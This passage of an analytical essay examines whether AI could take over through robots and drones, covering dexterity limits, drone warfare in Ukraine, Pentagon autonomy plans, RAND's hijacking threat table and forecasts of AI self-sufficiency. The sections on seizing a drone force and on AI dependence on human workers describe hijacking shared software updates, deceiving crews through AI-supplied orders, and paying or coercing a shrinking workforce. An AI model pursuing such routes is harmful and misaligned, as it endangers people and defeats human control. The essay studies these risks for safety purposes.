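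Robot training data is becoming less scarce. π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours, less than two years of a person's waking life. A newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements, or about 17 waking years, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). LingBot-VLA's developers found that its results kept improving as they increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

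General models could also improve robots. The writer ameliakmichael points out that robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data, and use fairly small language models to interpret instructions. Progress in the best general models has therefore had little effect on robots so far. Astra's results suggest this may change.

### Brooks's case for touch and better hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that people depend on a rich sense of touch, which video can't record. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but he has also spent decades building humanoids.

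Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she needed four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, even though she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

He also argues that more data may not solve the problem the way it did for speech, images and language. In those fields, engineers already knew how to record the important information and prepare it for a computer. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so even a million hours of video might leave out what a robot needs to learn.

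Hands and batteries also limit what robots can do. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robots still use two-part grippers or suction cups. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled ones can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

Falling is another problem. A humanoid twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks calculates that it needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its legs can hit someone very hard. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. This danger is a serious obstacle to using humanoids in hospitals and homes, but it would matter much less in a building where an AI had no people to protect.

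Several readers objected in the comments on Brooks's essay. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory job requires. People often have to reach into places they can't see, such as the pocket of a bag, and recognise things by feel.

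Another reader suggested that robots might learn dexterity mostly by watching, rather than by touch. Language models became fluent from text alone, although sceptics had said a computer could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. The reader admitted that robots would need far more data on hand movements than anyone has.

The best evidence against Brooks so far may be Physical Intelligence's results on the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed and Brooks's essay cites. They include turning a key and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Physical Intelligence tried some of them and succeeded about 52% of the time on average, in most cases with less than nine hours of training data per task. Holson called the key a very hard test of precision, especially for a robot that can't sense force.

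This shows that robots can do more with vision than one might expect from Brooks's essay. But he also warned that robots would learn single tasks and fail to generalise, and the company didn't show its robot opening any other locks. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks still called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

Both sides could be right about different jobs. Astra did well in BEHAVIOR without a sense of touch, but it was working in a simulator that gave it almost perfect distance measurements. Better software might be enough for loading shelves or turning valves that move easily, but work with hidden, stiff or fragile parts probably needs better hands too.

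### In a power station, a chip factory and a repair job

Robots could already take over some inspections in a power station. The Elios 3, a $29,000 drone, can fly itself through boilers and cooling towers and scan them in 3D. A humanoid could probably patrol a familiar route, carry boxes and press a switch it had trained on. It could also go somewhere too hot or radioactive for people while an engineer steered it remotely. Wang expects dangerous work to be among the first commercially viable uses of teleoperated humanoids.

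Maintenance is much harder. To replace a leaking valve, a robot might have to free a stuck bolt, notice that the thread is damaged and fit a new seal without tearing it. In 2025, SemiAnalysis classed even threading a screw correctly as a research problem.

Chip factories already use specialised machines to carry silicon wafers between stages, so a humanoid would add little there. It would be more useful for installing and servicing the production equipment, if it could do so. But that work often involves cables and delicate parts in cramped spaces, and as of February 2026 no robot had attempted the full task of connecting the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer. A humanoid might manage one connector after special training, as CATL's humanoids do, but a factory contains thousands of different parts.

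Unplanned repairs are probably the hardest task, because every fault is a little different and one mistake can ruin the job. If a repair takes 50 steps and the robot can't correct its errors, a 99% chance of success at each step gives it about a 61% chance of finishing the job (0.99⁵⁰). With 95% at each step, the chance falls to about 8%. A robot that noticed its mistakes would succeed more often, but it couldn't undo damage such as a snapped connector. For now, an AI that needed a broken pump fixed would do better to talk a person through the repair.

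## Drones and automated armed forces

Repairing a pump takes dexterous hands, but a small attack drone can destroy one just by reaching it and exploding. That may be why armies already have millions of flying robots, while factories and warehouses took only about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

The drone forces in the stories act more independently than today's drones. Skynet's pilotless machines hunt people, and in Christiano's story automated systems manage the drones that defend every city. Today's drones come much closer to those forces in number.

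### Millions of drones a year

Many of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small, cheap and single-use. A typical one is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera.

In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine produced 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, thinks the country could make 8 or 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone in 2026 (UA.NEWS, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

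Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* give lower estimates of about 4 million Ukrainian drones made in 2025 and 5 or 6 million that could be made in 2026. Part of the gap may come from counting what factories could make instead of what they do make, since TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes Zelensky's 10 million as capacity. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year.

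The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones have hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026, though TechRadar notes that outsiders would find this figure hard to check. WhoWhatWhy reported in 2025 that small explosive drones caused 70% to 80% of casualties at the front. Drones have also killed many people in wars supported by much less industry. In Sudan, they caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to United Nations figures in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

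Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. Ukraine needs so many partly because an explosive drone destroys itself when it hits something, and others crash or lose their signal on the way. Anyone who seized these drones would have fewer after every attack, and would need the factories and their workers to replace them.

### From launch to attack

A drone strike has five steps, and software has taken over some of them much further than others:

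1. **Launch.** Soldiers usually bring the drone within range, fit its battery and explosive charge, and send it off.
2. **Navigation.** A pilot usually steers over a radio or satellite link. Some drones can find their own way by comparing the view from their cameras with stored satellite maps.
3. **Target choice.** A person usually picks the target on a screen and marks it for the drone. Software can help by pointing out vehicles and soldiers.
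4. **Final approach.** Many drones can now follow a marked target by themselves, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.
5. **Attack.** The charge explodes at the target. If the link has already gone, nobody can call the drone off.

The final approach became automatic early because it is where pilots most often lose contact with the drone. In 2024 Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That guidance covered the last 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight. Trench Art reports that this guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and longer-range models in 2026.

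Software has also become better at recognising targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put recognition range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres. It also found that autonomous navigation made a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. An army short of pilots and under constant jamming has good reason to want more autonomy. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

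Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that people were still heavily involved in controlling every system on the battlefield, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A Ukrainian drone developer known as "Walrus" thinks Ukraine and Russia can already build fully autonomous drones but don't yet use them widely. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, he predicted that their use would increase over the following 18 months.

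In at least one deadly strike, software seems to have chosen the target. A Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators concluded that people had sent it to the area but software had picked exactly what to hit, probably some propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024, using an autonomous setting reportedly called "Terminator mode".

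The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a weapon qualifies if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. But a drone can meet this definition and still depend on soldiers to carry it, charge it and decide where to send it, all of which a robot army would have to do for itself.

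An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to still need operators for years, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. This risk is a good reason for an army to keep its operators, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care whom it hit.

The number of pilots limits how many drones an army can fly at once, so both sides in the Ukraine war want one person to be able to command a group. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred missions with software that lets the drones in a small group decide which strikes first and adapt if one fails. Large swarms have been much harder to build than their developers expected.

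### The Pentagon's new command

The United States is planning to buy and organise autonomous weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. An officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use, would lead it. Hegseth named the preparatory work Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated a larger and more heavily armoured French army. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he argues that cheap, precise weapons in huge numbers now threaten expensive ships and aircraft.

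The command doesn't exist yet, but the Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027. A memo published on 3 December includes plans to name a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president could create the command without waiting for Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

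The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion in the 2027 financial year for its autonomous warfare group, which started with $225 million. That is more than the request for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's bet on autonomous warfare*. Congress may not grant it all, but few governments could match even a small part of it.

These plans don't put an AI in charge of American forces. Ryan (2026) writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command would support the existing regional commands, which people run. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons and told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The directive in force since 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't clearly require a person to approve each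 strike.

The government and AI companies have also fought over how the military may use AI. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use it for anything it considered lawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. A company's refusal could delay the use of its model in weapons, but the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

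### Two more years of talks in Geneva

International rules are developing more slowly than the weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks at the United Nations in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two years developing possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a rule book immediately. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda. The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to extend the talks a significant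 achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

Even a strong treaty would be hard to enforce. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Alabama Public Radio that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. A drone with a human pilot may also look identical to one without, which would make inspection harder.

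A rule that a person must choose every target would make a takeover harder, because an AI would have to persuade or deceive the people who choose. The rule would do less to control changes to the drones' software, since a treaty about targeting could leave each army to decide who may make them.

### RAND's warning about civilian robots

An AI might also look for machines outside the armed forces. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines what could happen if someone hostile took control of the robots in a country's streets, homes and workplaces. It does not cover robots that an enemy state builds for its own wars.

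They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Many robots will accept instructions or new software over a network, and an attacker could reach many of them at once through a shared flaw. An AI able to do any intellectual task a person can might find such flaws more easily, and could then direct the robots intelligently. The police and soldiers responding would be heavily outnumbered.

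RAND's threat table sets three types of attacker against four levels of harm. Individuals might use hijacked robots to stalk people or extort money, and at worst cause one mass-casualty event. Organised groups could at worst cause several such events. Hostile states could escalate from threatening leaders to an insurgency, and then to general warfare fought by people, AI and robots together.

The table has no row for an AI acting on its own, though Vermeer and colleagues mention that possibility elsewhere in the paper. They mostly describe people using AI against other people, which would not be an AI takeover. But if the wrong person can control a robot, an AI program may be able to as well.

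They propose safe design first, then security, then laws for whatever risk remains. Under the simpler proposals, a robot would accept updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station, ignore wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller, and have no more strength, speed or computing power than its job requires. This last restriction would limit the damage from hijacking, since even a clever hijacker can't do much harm with a robot vacuum. Other proposals would keep human-level AI out of robot controllers and give authorised people a secure way to shut robots down.

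Vermeer and colleagues accept that most such limits have an economic cost, since the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. Emergency shutdown also requires a way to reach a robot that has gone wrong, and an attacker could try to use the same channel. The channel is probably still worth having, because having no way to stop the robot would be worse.

The phrase about a software update exaggerates the present danger. RAND's count combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and an update can't add hands to a car or give a cheap drone a computer large enough to run a leading AI model. Humanoids, which might do more varied harm, still number in the tens of thousands. The warning is more convincing about a future in which millions of capable robots share the same software. Vermeer and colleagues want rules in place before those robots arrive.

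Driverless taxis are perhaps the nearest thing to such a fleet today. In November, Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides across the country changed what thousands of cars did. A hijacker with the same access might also change the cars' behaviour, though Waymo's staff would presumably notice quickly.

### Could an AI seize a drone force?

Military drones increasingly share parts and software, which would help a hijacker. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a Ukrainian recognition module that fits several types of drone. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's drone office will enforce common technical standards and open designs across the services. WhoWhatWhy's report includes the claim that an army can update drone software across the battlefield overnight. If so, whoever controlled the update system might change many drones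 before anyone inspected one.

Growing autonomy in drones would also help an AI attempting a takeover. An AI that seized 10,000 piloted drones would have to fly them all itself over links that an opponent could jam. Drones that could navigate and choose targets on their own would need much less of its attention.

But drone fleets contain many different models. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, including many unmanned systems, according to UA.NEWS. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says that better technology sometimes appears before the army has finished buying the previous version. An attack that exploits a flaw in one model might not work on the next. The Pentagon also wants each regional command to choose its own mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model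 for Autonomous Warfare*. Common standards could weaken the protection this variety offers, but equipment can work together without running identical software.

Separate networks would be another obstacle. Russia lost access to the satellite internet service Starlink earlier this year, and a hijacked fleet could also lose a communications system it doesn't own. The Strategist reports that Russia then relied more on mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, so cutting a fleet off may work only until it finds another connection.

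Autonomy can also protect a drone from hijackers. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia and nearby strikes contained no communication antennas. Such a drone needs no pilot, but nobody can send it new orders in flight. To take control of it, an AI would have to change its software before launch, while soldiers still had it.

Those soldiers may be the biggest obstacle to a hijacker. Most drones spend nearly all their time on the ground, and a hijacker can't use one that is in a crate without a battery. Somebody has to charge the drones, load them, move them within range and replace their broken parts. The US Army plans to add drone and robotics specialists to all the units that need them, so for now more autonomy means more jobs maintaining the machines.

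Distance protects people from drones less than it used to. Many FPV drones can reach only targets near the front, but some Ukrainian models now work more than 100 kilometres behind it, and others have struck targets over 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. People far from a seized stockpile wouldn't necessarily be safe, although the longest-range drones are bigger and harder to replace.

A sudden seizure would therefore probably give an AI one attack, using whatever was already charged, armed and within range. That could kill many people. The AI would need the crews to cooperate for a second attack, and by then they would know something was wrong.

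An AI that already supplied an army's maps, target lists and orders might not have to seize anything. The crews could go on loading and launching drones, believing they were obeying their commanders. This is closer to Christiano's story than to a hijacking, and it depends on how much command work people have handed over to AI. Using different kinds of drones would help little, since the same crews would launch all of them.

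### Destroying things and holding ground

Drones are much better at stopping people from using land than at using it. Firsov says Ukraine's drones help hold back Russian advances and that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of soldiers to a few. Russia still sends infantry to take the ground.

Ukraine has captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, according to a headline in The Decoder. This shows that an army can sometimes take a place without sending soldiers into it. But a military position may be a trench or a damaged building, where the only task is to keep the enemy out. Governing a town would require machines that could tell residents from fighters, search homes and stay for months, or people willing to do that work.

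Drones are even less able to run an economy. Ukrainian drones can set fire to an oil terminal deep inside Russia, but people have to put out the fire and rebuild the tanks. An AI that used drones against a country's energy supply might also shut down the data centres it ran on.

An AI with armed drones might do better to threaten an attack, as Colossus does with its missiles, than to carry one out. But like Colossus, it would then depend on the people it was threatening, who would have to charge, supply and repair its drones.

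## How many people AI depends on, and how fast robots could replace them

Drones need crews, but the servers that AI runs on depend on far more people, most of whom have never worked on AI.

### From the quartz mine to the server room

The work begins in mines, where miners drill and blast rock, drive loaders and mend the crushers. Makers of silicon ingots rely on very pure quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Globaia's *AI Chain* maps the routes of several materials, including this quartz. Other workers refine minerals into ultra-pure silicon, special gases and light-sensitive chemicals, and slice the ingots into wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. According to Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a few countries supply most of the raw minerals, and a few companies refine them.

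People in a chip factory mostly look after machines. Technicians clean them and replace worn parts, and engineers investigate when too many chips come out faulty. The most advanced chips need a printing machine that makes extreme ultraviolet light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and it has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to *The Silicon Leash* by the blogger dnhkng. A new factory that uses them costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

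Data centres need builders, electricians and pipefitters to build them, then a smaller staff to replace failed servers, reconnect cables and service the cooling. They also depend on people who run power stations, overhaul turbines and repair power lines after storms. The energy sector employed 76 million people in 2024, including 22.6 million who worked on generating, moving and storing electricity, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*.

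Without these people, AI would lose its electricity long before it ran out of chips. Chip factories matter more for growth, and they may depend on people the longest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI and robots will probably take over chip production later than software research or chip design.

### Tens of millions, or a few thousand

In a debate with Lee published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She said she would like someone to map the whole production chain and count them properly.

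The electricity figures show why it is hard to count the people AI depends on. If data centres use about 2% of the world's electricity, their proportional share of the world's 22.6 million electricity workers is about 450,000. But an AI would need more than those workers, because the same power stations and cables serve everyone. The workers also need food, fuel, roads and doctors, so the total depends on how much of the surrounding economy one includes.

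Cotra wants to track how many people AI depends on, because a fall to thousands would make a takeover easier. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to control or satisfy much of a functioning society. If it needed only 5,000, it could pay each of them $1 million a year for $5 billion, about a tenth of what Alphabet spent on capital equipment in one quarter of 2026. It could also threaten them, or watch them all closely enough to catch sabotage. Cotra says a small number of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough. But each remaining worker could cause more trouble, since the AI would have fewer people to replace anyone who refused.

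How easily an AI could replace the people it depends on also depends on the skills they need. It would have trouble replacing 10,000 experienced chip engineers, but if untrained people could do the work by following its instructions through an earpiece, it could choose from most of the adult population.

Lee doubts the number could fall so far. Cotra described an AI society with millions of robots and only thousands of people doing odd jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee replied that the odd jobs are scattered around the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it would be more than thousands.

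### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain and multiply itself without people. She added in her January post that this might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10% to 20%. His median estimate is fifty years.

Much of Lee's caution comes from watching simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots were bringing people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects they needed more engineering and human maintenance than their thin profits could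 easily pay for.

Lee expects humanoids to take even longer. He thinks going from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years, and he doesn't think anyone is close to that prototype. Cotra suspects that poor control limits today's humanoids more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and the main question would be how many there are.

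One of Lee's strongest objections is that robots need repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out won't pay for itself, however good its software is. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee thinks matching this might require a technology completely different from steel and plastic. Cotra replied that AI might develop one, perhaps based on biology, before conventional robots are good enough. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it might take decades.

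Both suggested ways to work around poor hardware. Lee said that many cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example by adding bigger knobs. He also said that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep replacing them even if they broke down every week. Repair is therefore a much bigger problem for an AI that needs tens of millions of bodies.

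Lee's argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, is about minds more than bodies. He imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind its machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

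Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any takeover, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argued that a more capable AI could work out what was missing by reading the textbooks, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The first reply applies only to jobs that someone has automated before the takeover. The second is more general, but an AI whose power supply was failing might not have time to learn by trial and error.

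They also disagreed about what kind of robots companies will buy. Lee expects mostly specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns. This could automate 95% to 99% of a job and still leave AI dependent on people for the rest. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path as mental work. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but then models with broad training became able to code, hold conversations and write essays at around the same time. She thinks general-purpose robots will take over many of the jobs that specialised machines can't do.

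Finally, they argued about whether automation would be profitable. Lee asked whether a chip factory would run much faster without its workers. If not, its owner would save only their wages. Cotra and the moderator, Clara Collier, answered that the bigger gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want, and efforts to build factories in America have run short of trained people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but returned to his earlier objection, wondering whether the Taiwanese experts' knowledge was what was scarce.

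The profit motive is weaker for automating the obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robots, since nobody would have to design a special machine for every small supplier. Much of her forecast depends on robots becoming that flexible.

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. Such a rise may have begun, as Counterpoint Research expects 2026 shipments to be about three times those of 2025. But according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's latest count, most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials. Lee also wanted to see robots become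 cheaper and easier to repair, and shipment figures are little evidence of that.

### Robots that build robots

Both forecasts depend on how fast robots could multiply once they were good enough. The research organisation Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for rapid, self-reinforcing growth in which robots build more robots and factories. Its rough research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this growth into three stages and warns that a faster explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of taking over rely on new physical infrastructure.

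In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that constant advice could make workers about twice as productive and that better management could make firms about three times as productive. People who lose office jobs might also double the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. This seems optimistic. The threefold figure comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and some of the best firms may be more productive because they have better machines or customers, which AI advice can't provide.

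In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers until factories can run and reproduce without human labour. The factories would only need to reproduce as a group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind them, and a third the steel for both. The final stage is nanotechnology, where much smaller machines could copy themselves much faster.

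The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought used two methods to estimate that AI-controlled robot factories could at first double it in about a year with today's physical technology.

One estimate compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all that added value went into new buildings and equipment, replacing the original stock would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

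The other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, might do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing population of robots would need new factories, and building them quickly would be expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one to two years, then halves it because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's current cost.

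Forethought treats the one-year result as tentative. Its summary of the real-world case gives a longer estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each and the growth rate doubled after every three, the next three doublings would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that would take nine months. The population would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of nine years at a constant pace.

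Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that complex things can multiply quickly, but making more robots also requires manufacturing microchips. The comparison is much weaker evidence than the factory figures, and it concerns a distant stage of the process.

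### Growth calculated from government tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), published on LessWrong. Binder used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and other official data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out. From these, Binder worked out how quickly an economy without human workers could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made.

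Suppose a single industry uses 40 cents of materials for every dollar it produces in a year and needs another 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves 50 cents for expansion. If producing another dollar a year requires 80 cents' worth of new equipment, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 a year. In symbols, *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *k*, where *g* is the growth rate, *a* is materials, *d* is replacement and *k* is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. Steady growth at rate *g* doubles output in 0.693 ÷ *g* years, or about 13 months in this example.

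The real calculation does this for 398 sectors at once and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. Binder then adds a sector that makes robots and another that supplies computing. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing labor worth $30 an hour. That labor is worth about $260,000 a year, so the body pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder's estimates account for worsening ore deposits, the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and construction delays. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work but that production technology doesn't otherwise improve.

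| Use of factories | Doubling time if the economy reinvests everything | Doubling time if people consume part of the output |
|---|---|---|
| The most that manufacturers could sustain in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

The result doesn't depend much on cheap robots. Binder found that, before allowing for mining costs and delays, an economy whose robots and computing cost ten times as much would still double in just over two years, even if factories ran only the hours they do today. Robots and chips are a small part of what such an economy needs, and most of the work goes into machinery, metals and buildings.

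Binder's figure of about a year fits Forethought's, but the two aren't independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its factory method, and both estimates use American data and assume that AI can do all the work.

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast, with too many shops and offices and too few makers of machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

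The most serious technical objection in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* came from a commenter who thought that extra money might not be enough to quickly expand an industry as complicated as advanced chip making. Binder answered that chip making needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that expanding it further could make up for the long wait for new factories. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he conceded that his figures might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Data in dollars has this weakness because it can show that the economy makes enough machinery overall without showing whether it makes enough of the machines that only ASML knows how to build.

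Binder has a good reply to the worry that a few jobs will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works well for growth but less well for self-sufficiency, because an economy could double every year and still stop if the people doing the last 5% of tasks disappeared. Lee could therefore be right about the jobs that robots can't finish even if Binder is right about everything else.

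The calculation also can't show whether full automation will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. Binder says economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he says they may be right.

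### Twenty giant factories and a shortage of gears

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly people could make more robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, so their estimates depend much less on future AI than Binder's do.

They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because growth from a few hundred machines is easy and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of four-legged robots, at about 81,000 a year, had been doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a much older product, had been doubling about every eight years.

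Wars give some idea of how a sudden surge in demand might affect production. The figures below are the factors by which wartime production grew each year.

| Product | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
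| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Denain and Rivière imagine a similar surge starting at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year. Three years of such growth would bring it to 10 million to 30 million a year. Capable robots might attract even more money than these wartime products did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which investors in an ordinary boom can't do.

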